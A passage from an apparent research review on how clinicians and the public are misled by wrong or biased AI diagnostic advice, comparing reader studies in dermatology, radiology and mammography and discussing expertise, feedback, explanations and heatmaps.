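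The same switching rate can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts. If readers abandon 39% of their right answers and correct none of their wrong ones, accuracy falls by 35 points on images they would otherwise get right 90% of the time, but by only 12 points on images they would otherwise get right 30% of the time. Switching rates are useful for comparing how readily people give way to wrong advice, but what matters to patients is the fall in accuracy.

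When there are more than two possible diagnoses, readers can also switch from one wrong answer to another. Neither figure includes these switches, even though the advice influenced the reader and might change the treatment.

The dermatologists seemed barely able to tell good advice from bad. They switched 46% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, compared with 39% for wrong advice, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The AI's displayed confidence could have helped them, since it averaged 33% when the AI wrongly contradicted a dermatologist and 65% when it rightly did so. They switched more often when its confidence was high, but not consistently enough to keep its errors from cancelling most of their gains.

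This experiment is stronger than most in that a few odd images cannot explain the result. Each dermatologist saw different images, so about 200 different images carried wrong advice. The main limitation is that only 12 dermatologists took part, and the 95% confidence interval for the 39% runs from 23% to 56%. All 12 also co-wrote the paper.

### Two wrong cases for 50 general practitioners

General practitioners (GPs) see skin problems before dermatologists do and decide whom to refer. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) showed 50 British GPs photographs of ten skin lesions, each with a short patient history. The GPs chose a diagnosis and a plan, saw the output of a fictitious AI, and then kept or changed their answers.

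The AI was right on eight lesions and wrong on two. It called one benign lesion malignant and one malignant lesion benign.

| Lesions | Correct diagnosis, before and after | Correct plan, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 everyday cases, correct advice | 73.6% to 86.8% | 82.4% to 90% |
| 3 uncertain cases, correct advice | 37.5% to 54% | 44% to 62.5% |
| 2 cases with wrong advice | 46% to 22% | 54% to 25% |

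When the advice was wrong, the GPs' share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and their share of correct plans fell by 29. More than half of the diagnoses they had got right alone were now wrong. The fall in correct plans matters more, because a GP who gives a cancer the wrong name but still refers the patient urgently has done the important part of the job.

The paper's abstract reports the rise from 73.6% to 86.8% alongside a finding that only 10% of the GPs could correctly disagree with the AI when it was wrong. The first two figures are the share of correct answers on the five everyday cases, while the 10% is the share of GPs who scored above zero on a resilience index. The researchers calculated this index from each GP's answers to the two cases in which the AI was wrong.

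Fifty GPs each diagnosed two lesions, and 22 of their 100 answers were right after the wrong advice. Each GP could give at most two of those right answers, so at least 11 GPs (22%) rejected the wrong diagnosis at least once. The 90% figure therefore can't be the share of GPs who accepted the wrong diagnosis both times.

With wrong advice on only two images, the margin of error would be about ±43 percentage points if the harm varied as much as in the earlier worked example.

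The participants knew that the exercise was a simulation without a real AI, and 76% of them had under five years' experience. Regular users of a dermatoscope resisted wrong advice better, but the resilient group had only about five GPs, so this finding would need to be tested in a larger study.

### Keeping a list of diagnoses

Doctors who are unsure about a rash often keep a list of possibilities, called a differential diagnosis. An AI's suggestion can join that list without replacing the doctor's first choice. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, with 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians and some other doctors from 39 countries.

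The doctors saw clinical photographs, mostly of eight inflammatory-looking diseases, and entered up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. If the AI's suggestion differed from theirs, they could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. They learned the reference diagnosis after each image.

The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of two models. One was a real network whose top-ranked diagnosis was right 47% of the time. They made the other by replacing a random selection of that network's errors with the right diagnosis, which raised its accuracy to 84%. They told the doctors that the AI was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

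On the eight main diseases, the weaker model raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% and that of primary-care physicians' from 13% to 22%. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in each group, and neither drop was statistically significant. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the model gave one.

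Much of this apparent resilience could come from low unaided accuracy, since primary-care physicians had only about 13 points to lose. The share of right answers lost is a fairer measure for comparison with the other experiments, but calculating it assumes that, without AI, the doctors in the study by Groh and colleagues were as accurate on the images given wrong suggestions as on the rest.

| Readers | Unaided accuracy | Harm | Share of right answers lost |
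|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues, dermatologists | 56% | 22 points | 39% |
| Micocci and colleagues, GPs | 46% | 24 points | at least 52% |
| Groh and colleagues, dermatologists | 27% | 1.2 points | about 4% |
| Groh and colleagues, primary-care physicians | 13% | 1.2 points | about 9% |

Even if the doctors' unaided accuracy was only half as high on the images that fooled the AI, they would still have lost only about 9% and 18% of their right answers, far less than in the other two experiments. Low unaided accuracy limited how far their accuracy could fall, but it probably doesn't explain why it fell so little.

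The list is a plausible reason, because it let doctors include a suggestion that they could not rule out. When all their own diagnoses were also wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians did so in 14%.

Doctors listed more wrong diagnoses with the AI, an effect that can't be seen from the leading diagnosis alone. Dermatologists' lists contained an average of 1.58 wrong diagnoses, up from 1.40 without the AI, and primary-care physicians' lists contained 1.72, up from 1.55. Each extra possibility might prompt a needless test. The researchers' main measure for the full list counts a case as correct if any of the doctor's three diagnoses or the added suggestion is right. Wrong advice can't lower that score, because adding a fourth diagnosis never removes a right one. A study that reports only whether the right diagnosis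 is somewhere on the list will therefore find no harm from wrong advice, however doctors respond to it.

Groh and colleagues also varied the order of the three buttons. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors used it nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion to the list nine points more often. The accuracy of the leading diagnosis with AI was then 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary-care physicians. Steering doctors towards the list kept many correct suggestions from becoming the leading diagnosis, so even if it protects against wrong advice, it reduces the gain from correct advice.

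### Learning from feedback

The feedback after each image may also help explain why the doctors lost so few answers. About half of the weaker model's suggestions were wrong, and its users could notice this within a few images. If equal numbers of doctors used each model, roughly three-quarters of all wrong suggestions came from the weaker one. The 1.2-point harm therefore mostly reflects doctors who had good reason to distrust their AI.

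Some evidence suggests that the doctors learned from experience how much to trust their model. On the 236 images for which both models made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their diagnoses in 47% of cases with the better model and 40% with the weaker one. Primary-care physicians changed theirs in 61% and 54%. The suggestions were identical and nobody had told the doctors how accurate their model was, so the difference must come from their experience with it.

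Readers learn from this kind of feedback how far to trust a model in general, but not which suggestion is wrong. The feedback could also make a very good model's rare errors more dangerous, because readers would learn that the model is usually right.

The dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues received their results halfway through the AI-assisted part. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 39% of the time before this feedback and 52% afterwards. The rounded counts suggest that when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched about two in five times both before and after. The feedback seems to have made them more willing to accept correct advice but no better at spotting the AI's errors, though each dermatologist saw only about five such errors in each half.

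Neither experiment had a group without feedback, and every doctor in the study by Groh and colleagues could list several diagnoses. To separate the effects of feedback and of listing several diagnoses, researchers could randomly give some readers feedback and others none, then let half of each group enter a list while the other half enters a single diagnosis. They would need images that the readers usually diagnose correctly, so that wrong advice could lower their accuracy.

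### Light and dark skin

Many skin diseases look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for instance, is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Groh and colleagues chose images to cover the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1 (the lightest skin) to type 6 (the darkest). They compared types 1–4 with types 5 and 6.

Without AI, doctors were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and the gap was seven points among primary-care physicians who saw mostly white patients. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer that can resemble a harmless rash, both dermatologists and primary-care physicians chose a biopsy less often when the patient had dark skin.

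The weaker AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. With its help, primary-care physicians became more accurate on both, but they improved more on light skin, so the gap widened by about five points. It did not widen significantly among dermatologists. The researchers suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin and so have more trouble judging the AI's suggestions.

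*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, in which 153 primary-care physicians received AI suggestions that were right about 79% of the time. The gap between light and dark skin narrowed from 4.6 to 2.9 points instead of widening. Xu and colleagues think the two experiments differ because a good model narrows the gap and a mediocre one widens it. That fits both results, but neither the 4.6-point gap nor the 2.9-point gap was statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether the gap narrowed at all.

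These comparisons combine correct and wrong advice, so they do not show whether doctors follow a wrong suggestion more readily on dark skin, which would be a separate cause of unequal care. An experiment could test this by showing doctors the same wrong diagnosis with images of the same disease on light and dark skin, chosen so that doctors find them equally difficult without AI.

### Language-model explanations for the public

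Average gains from skin AI are still growing. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that their model improved clinicians' skin cancer diagnosis by 11% and non-dermatologists' diagnosis of 128 skin conditions by 16.5%. People without medical training can now also show a chatbot a photograph of a mole and get an answer with a fluent explanation.

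Xu and colleagues tested such explanations on 623 members of the public. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, each person judged whether 12 images showed a melanoma or a mole. The advice came from a purpose-built network, and the researchers chose images so that the network was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the network's answer and its confidence, while others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images.

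| Display | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Two other displays, a heatmap and a set of similar images, gave intermediate results. In the researchers' statistical model, the explanation made the drop under wrong advice 4.8 points larger (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so the extra harm could be very small or fairly large.

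The researchers gave GPT-4V the network's diagnosis and prompted it to explain from the image why the diagnosis was right, even when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case, the network classified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so the explanation probably sounded like confirmation from the image itself.

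The experiment does not show how often a chatbot would make mistakes of its own when diagnosing photographs. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that such models are markedly less accurate in real consultations than on public test sets, mostly because they miss or misread visual features. Results from curated photographs may therefore lead the public to overestimate how often the advice is right.

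Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study after its publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence that they resisted the wrong explanations. The 153 primary-care physicians had to name the disease themselves, a harder task than the public's, and without AI their leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also count as unaffected.

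The low accuracy undermines another of the study's measures. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions on average. Someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those images wrong, even if the AI had no influence on them. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of deference.

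The researchers also varied whether participants answered before or after seeing the advice. More people met the definition of deferential when they saw the advice first. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, presents this as a reason to make users commit to a diagnosis first. Among the public, however, the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences, and final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

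### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology used a language model that cited references for its answers. The study used written questions instead of images, but it yields the same kinds of statistics. The physicians answered each question, saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

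Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Physicians therefore switched in about 35% of these cases, close to the 39% that Maron and colleagues found with images. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, physicians were right 48 times before its advice and 31 times after it, so their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%, or by about 18 points.

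The 35% average combines two very different rates. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought that at least one source supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought that none did.

The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the switching. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The errors with supportive sources may also have been more plausible from the start, as with the well-argued mistakes in the Korean experiment on chest images.

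## Whether experts resist wrong advice better

When given wrong advice, experienced readers are usually more accurate than inexperienced ones. They are also more accurate without any advice, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that they resist wrong advice better. A fair comparison has to account for each group's accuracy without advice.

### Comparing groups with different starting points

In this invented example, specialists and trainees read the same images, first alone and then with wrong advice. Nobody corrects an initially wrong answer.

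| Readers | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with wrong advice | Harm | Share of right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22% |
| Trainees | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 40% |

Wrong advice adds 20 wrong diagnoses per 100 images in each group, so the specialists remain 40 points more accurate than the trainees. By the measure in the last column, however, the specialists resist better, because they lose 20 of their 90 right answers while the trainees lose 20 of their 50.

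The measures can even rank the two groups in opposite orders. If the specialists had fallen to 60%, they would have lost 30 points, more than the trainees did, but abandoned a smaller share of their right answers (33%).

In the chest radiograph experiment by Gaube and colleagues, whether radiologists resisted wrong advice better than other physicians depends on how the loss of accuracy is measured. The experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with unaided reading. The gap in accuracy between the two was slightly larger for radiologists in percentage points, but smaller as a share of each group's accuracy with correct advice, at about 45% compared with 50% for other physicians.

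The share of right answers that readers abandon after wrong advice is closer to what people mean by resistance than the percentage-point drop in accuracy, but it depends on which answers were right at the start. Specialists get some difficult images right that trainees get wrong, and they may be unsure of those answers. More of the trainees' right answers are lucky guesses, which they have little reason to defend. Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing the groups on images that other specialists and other trainees nearly always get right without AI advice.

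*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) tested an AI that analyses sound instead of images. When the AI was wrong, clinicians' accuracy fell by 8.7 points, from 38.6% to 29.9%. They had initially been right in 102 of those assessments and switched to the AI's wrong answer in 24 (23.5%). The paper's comparison by experience, however, combines correct and wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points among less experienced clinicians and 6.0 points among more experienced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

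### False alarms on brain scans

One small experiment largely avoids the problem of unequal starting points, because its three groups gave similar unaided ratings to the places the AI wrongly marked. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) on 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's blood vessels. On ten of the scans, a commercial AI product had marked at least one false aneurysm, such as a harmless loop in a vessel.

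Three readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, an average of 45 days apart. The table shows how often they rated an aneurysm "certainly absent" where the AI had falsely marked one.

| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
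|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

A reader who moves from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" has lost confidence but has not yet made a wrong diagnosis. But the residents' doubts would have affected patients, because their recommendations for a follow-up MRI at these places rose from 9 to 21. The neuroradiologists' recommendations fell from 8 to 6.

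The neuroradiologists may have judged each AI mark on its merits, or they may have ignored the software. They found 94% of the real aneurysms without AI, compared with 69% for the residents, so they had few chances to show that they would accept correct advice. Each group had three readers, so the result may also reflect differences among these nine people more than their levels of training. Kim and colleagues report testing the change within each group, but not the difference between groups.

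The experiment included no false-negative advice. Many readers assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to find nearly every aneurysm and worried little about what it might miss. Some of the more experienced readers also said that in practice they might order follow-up for an unlikely AI finding to avoid legal trouble, so their resistance in the experiment may not carry over to the clinic.

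### Twenty residents in Ankara

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation from Ankara University, found an even sharper contrast. Ten of its residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. They worked through 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had one version with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and the researchers randomly assigned which version each resident saw.

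| Residents | Correct plan, correct advice | Correct plan, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers, the share of correct plans fell from 92% to 48% among juniors and rose from 88% to 96% among seniors, though the seniors' rise could be due to chance. The seniors also recognised which estimates to distrust. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones, while the juniors' was 4 in correct estimates and 3 in wrong ones.

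However, the cases described the mammogram or ultrasound findings in words, so nobody had to spot a tumour or decide whether a shadow was one. The residents had to know what the findings implied, which a breast imaging rotation teaches. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and half of all the estimates were wrong. A resident who understood the description therefore had clear evidence against the wrong advice and good reason to distrust its source.

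The experiment had no unaided arm, so the juniors' 32-point gap combines harm from wrong advice with any gain from correct advice. When residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite wrong advice, they still followed the wrong estimate in their plan 19.4% of the time, so researchers should record the plan as well as the diagnosis.

### The results side by side

The table compares these results with those from the earlier experiments. It shows only the least and most expert groups. Arrows point from the result in the comparison condition to the result with wrong advice.

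| Study | Less expert readers | More expert readers | Number of experts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% | 5 | Other images with correct advice |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Followed 42% of wrong advice | Followed 30% | 2 | None |
| Gaube and colleagues | Accuracy 75% → 38% | 90% → 50% | 138 | Same images with correct advice |
| *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* | Correct plans 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% | 10 | Same cases with correct advice |
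| Kim and colleagues | "Certainly absent" 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% | 3 | Unaided reading |
| Groh and colleagues | Lost 1.2 points | Lost 1.2 points | 389 | Unaided reading |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell | 14 | Unaided reading |
| Taib and colleagues | None tested | Sensitivity 71% → 39% | 10 | Unaided reading |
| Povyakalo and colleagues | Gained 1.6 points on easier cancers | Lost 14.5 points on harder cancers | 6 | Unaided reading, with correct and wrong marks pooled |

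Most of the studies with unaided readings included few experts. The exception is the skin experiment by Groh and colleagues, which had 389 dermatologists. They were right only 27% of the time without AI, so there were few right answers that wrong advice could change. Gaube and colleagues tested 138 radiologists on images that most of them could read, but took no unaided readings. No study in the table has a large group of experts, images they usually get right alone, and unaided readings of those images.

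### Years, specialty and task skill

Some of the "experts" in the table have practised for longer, some belong to the relevant specialty, and some are demonstrably better at the task. These traits usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm experiment had both more years in radiology and more specialised training than the residents. In Ankara, the senior residents differed from the juniors in both seniority and the breast imaging rotation.

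The study by Gaube and colleagues can partly separate the effect of years of experience from that of specialty. Among its radiologists, those with more years of experience were more accurate overall. This isn't evidence that they resisted wrong advice better, because three-quarters of the advice was correct, and years of experience did not significantly predict who followed both pieces of wrong advice.

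There is less evidence on task skill, and the encouraging result for regular dermatoscope users in the experiment by Micocci and colleagues is based on about five GPs who resisted the wrong advice.

Experience with AI is different from clinical expertise. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), AI advice lowered accuracy by 12 points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 9 points among 78 who had. The researchers estimated these drops in separate models, which doesn't test whether the two groups differ. Other studies group readers by profession, such as by comparing physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

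### 140 radiologists and the average effect of AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined years of experience, specialty, task skill and experience with AI in the same data. The 140 radiologists read chest radiographs from a set of 324 patient cases, with and without AI, and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the reference probability and counted a smaller error with AI as a benefit.

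The AI helped some radiologists and hindered others. In the half who benefited most, the average error shrank by 0.47 points, while in the other half it grew by 0.36. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and neither did accuracy without AI. The researchers used the first three to identify the radiologists likely to benefit more, but the error in that group shrank by 0.07 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest.

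The accuracy of the AI mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3). The AI's errors in this last group were all overestimates, so they resemble false-positive advice. Moderate underestimates were associated with slightly better readings. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring how radiologists think from such patterns, because the AI's errors may be correlated with other differences between cases.

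This study is good evidence against using seniority to decide who should get AI. It is weaker evidence about who resists wrong advice, because the researchers tested whether experience was related to the average effect of all the advice, most of which was accurate. Suppose one suggestion in ten is wrong. If novices gain 4 points from correct advice and lose 36 from wrong advice, while experts gain 1 and lose 9, the average effect is zero in both groups, even though wrong advice harms the novices four times as much.

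Yu and colleagues also show that using the same unaided readings both to identify skilled readers and as the baseline for the AI's effect can be misleading. With this method, the AI appeared to increase the best radiologists' error by 1.1 points. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another, the increase was only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance.

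Luck may explain part of the loss among the most skilled mammogram readers in the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues. Researchers who want to compare skilled and unskilled readers should measure skill on a separate set of images.

### The case that expertise protects

An expert can often explain why the AI is wrong. A neuroradiologist who recognises a vessel loop knows the software has wrongly marked it as an aneurysm, while a resident who doesn't recognise the loop has little reason to reject the mark. On this view, experts resist wrong advice because they have better evidence, so they should still accept correct advice.

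The evidence fits fairly well with the idea that experts resist wrong advice better. In four experiments with different images or tasks, the most experienced group followed wrong advice less or lost less accuracy than the least experienced. In the aneurysm experiment, the groups gave the wrongly marked places similar ratings without AI, so the difference between them with AI was not already there. In Ankara, the seniors trusted correct estimates more than the juniors did and wrong ones less, which general suspicion of AI would not produce. The very experienced mammogram readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also agreed with correct suggestions much more often than with wrong ones.

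Following AI less often does not necessarily mean that experts resist wrong advice better, because they may also reject correct advice. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of retinal images, trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions that conflicted with the AI's leading diagnosis, while experts changed 42.6%. Those figures combine correct and wrong advice. When readers of all levels kept their first decision, they wrongly rejected correct advice in 19.5% of cases and rightly rejected wrong advice in 3.5%, partly because the AI was seldom wrong.

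*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research by Jussupow and colleagues in which wrong advice misled novices more easily, but experienced radiologists more often ignored correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Researchers who claim that experts resist wrong advice should therefore also report how often experts reject correct advice.

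### The case that it does not

The ten British screening readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had little practice with AI but were otherwise expert, and they were reading the kind of image they read for a living. With false-negative advice, they still missed almost half of the cancers they would have found alone. The experiment included no novices, so it can't show whether the advice would have affected them more. But it shows that a hospital can't rely on senior readers to catch the cancers its software misses.

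In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower in quality than correct advice on a seven-point scale, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists were therefore better at sensing that something was wrong, but they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses.

Wrong advice also misled specialists in the skin experiments by Tschandl and colleagues and by Maron and colleagues.

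Experts can be less susceptible than novices and still lose a lot of accuracy, so these results are compatible with the evidence that expertise protects. The type of error may also matter. In the aneurysm experiment, the AI marked a spot that an expert could examine and dismiss. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed the cancer, so the reader had to find it without a prompt. The Ankara cases included cancers with falsely low risk estimates, but the text had already described the findings. Expertise may therefore help people judge a finding they are given more than it helps them keep searching when the AI reports none.

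The results from Gaube and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because the wrong advice in their study listed specific findings that the radiologists could have checked. The short time per case may have discouraged them from checking, though. Researchers could test the explanation by giving residents and specialists both false-negative and false-positive advice on images that both groups normally read correctly, with enough time to search.

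### Errors that persist without the AI

Knowing how to do a task doesn't guarantee resistance to wrong advice either. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people without medical expertise a task they could learn in minutes. Participants decided whether a tissue sample, shown as a grid of dark and light "cells", had an invented disease. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone had to pass a practice test before starting.

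In the first experiment, 85 psychology students saw a fictitious AI's answer beside each sample and 84 worked alone. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples, but it was wrong every time the cells were split 40/60 between dark and light. Students who worked alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of these ten samples, while those with the AI misclassified 2.21. Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other samples, so the AI's advice accounts for the extra errors rather than the difficulty of the task.

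The next two experiments each recruited about 200 people online and tested what happened after the AI was removed. The table shows the error rate on the 40/60 samples.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment, AI then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment, alone then AI | 7% | 37% |

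People who had used the AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. They also tended to extend the error to new samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so had no right answer. In the second experiment, they classified an average of 2.91 of five such samples in line with the AI's bias, compared with 2.15 among people who had always worked alone.

Doing the task alone first did not protect participants. The last group in the table had an error rate of 7% on the 40/60 samples before the AI appeared and 37% with it. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough either, since about 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed mistakes in its recommendations.

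The disease was invented, so participants had no medical knowledge with which to check the AI's suggestions. Some may have assumed that the AI was using information missing from their instructions, and so adopted its answer as a new rule. A radiologist who knows why a tumour looks the way it does has more reason to trust their own judgement. Vicente and Matute also tested participants immediately after they had used the AI, so the experiments don't show how long the errors would last.

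Residents are at greater risk than established specialists of adopting an AI's errors, because they may learn to read images while using it. If the AI consistently misses one kind of lesion, they could learn to overlook that lesion too, and a reader study that ends when the AI is switched off would not detect this. To test whether the errors persist, a study could train some residents with correct advice and others with biased advice, then have both groups read a final set of images without AI.

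## Biased models, explanations and withheld advice

Most planted errors in reader studies are scattered, but a systematically biased model makes errors that follow a rule, like the AI in the experiment by Vicente and Matute. Users could in principle detect that rule. A doctor who knows that a model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 can discount those warnings and still use the rest of its advice. But the rule is hard to discover from the errors alone, because the doctor has to see enough older patients, learn what each one turned out to have, and think of sorting the model's mistakes by age. The model's overall accuracy also reveals little, since a model that is right for 90% of younger patients but only 40% of those over 80 is still right 85% of the time if one patient in ten is over 80.

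An explanation might expose the rule before a doctor has seen the model make any mistakes. For example, a doctor could reject a pneumonia warning if a heatmap shows that it depends on the patient's bones. The FDA has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

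### 457 clinicians and three biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph. The clinicians judged separately how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were to be a cause.

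Each participant had nine vignettes. According to The Hospitalist, the first two had no AI, the next six had AI predictions, and the last had advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The rules are in the trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*.

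| Biased diagnosis | The model always gave a high score if |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more (obesity) |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the radiograph |

Each participant encountered only one of these biases. Predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well. A heatmap appeared on the radiograph whenever the AI's score for a diagnosis was above 50 out of 100. The researchers made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a common method that estimates how much each region of an image raised the model's score.

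The researchers trained a network to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, so that its heatmaps would match the bias. These heatmaps highlighted features such as bone density, which tends to fall with age. The heatmaps for the heart failure bias highlighted body fat, as co-author Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

The table shows accuracy across the three diagnoses, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in brackets.

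| Condition | Accuracy | Change from unaided, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The researchers conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The interval does not rule out a partial benefit. A gain of 7.2 points would offset more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models, though clinicians would still have been about four points less accurate than without AI.

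### What the 11-point fall covers

All three rules made the model report disease too often, so the experiment tested false-positive advice. Accuracy fell mainly because specificity did. The researchers' own example of a dangerous bias is the opposite, a model that underdiagnoses heart failure in women because women were underdiagnosed in its training data. Heatmaps like theirs could not expose that bias, because they appeared only when the score was above 50.

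The 11.3-point fall in accuracy may understate the effect on the diagnosis with the biased score. The registration defines accuracy as the share of correct answers among all assessments, three per patient. If the published figures follow that definition, only a third of the answers in a biased vignette concerned the biased diagnosis. Accuracy on that diagnosis would then have fallen by about 34 points, if accuracy on the other two stayed the same.

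The unaided answers also came from each clinician's first two vignettes, which showed different patients. Very old or obese patients may be harder to diagnose, so some of the fall might have occurred without AI. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random and both groups read biased vignettes.

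### Why the heatmaps raised no alarm

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the heatmaps obviously wrong, since they highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, and had expected participants to notice. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, which may be one reason they did not notice. Clinicians who have never heard of a model using age as a shortcut have little reason to suspect it when a heatmap highlights bones.

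A heatmap also shows where the model detected something, but not what it detected. Colour over the spine could mean that the model had estimated the patient's age or responded to lung tissue in front of the bone. Most participants were not image specialists, and the researchers suggest that clinicians with more training in reading these explanations might do better.

The advice was probably believable too, because pneumonia is common in very old people and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. Clinicians may have accepted a high-scoring diagnosis because it fitted the patient, regardless of what they thought of the heatmap.

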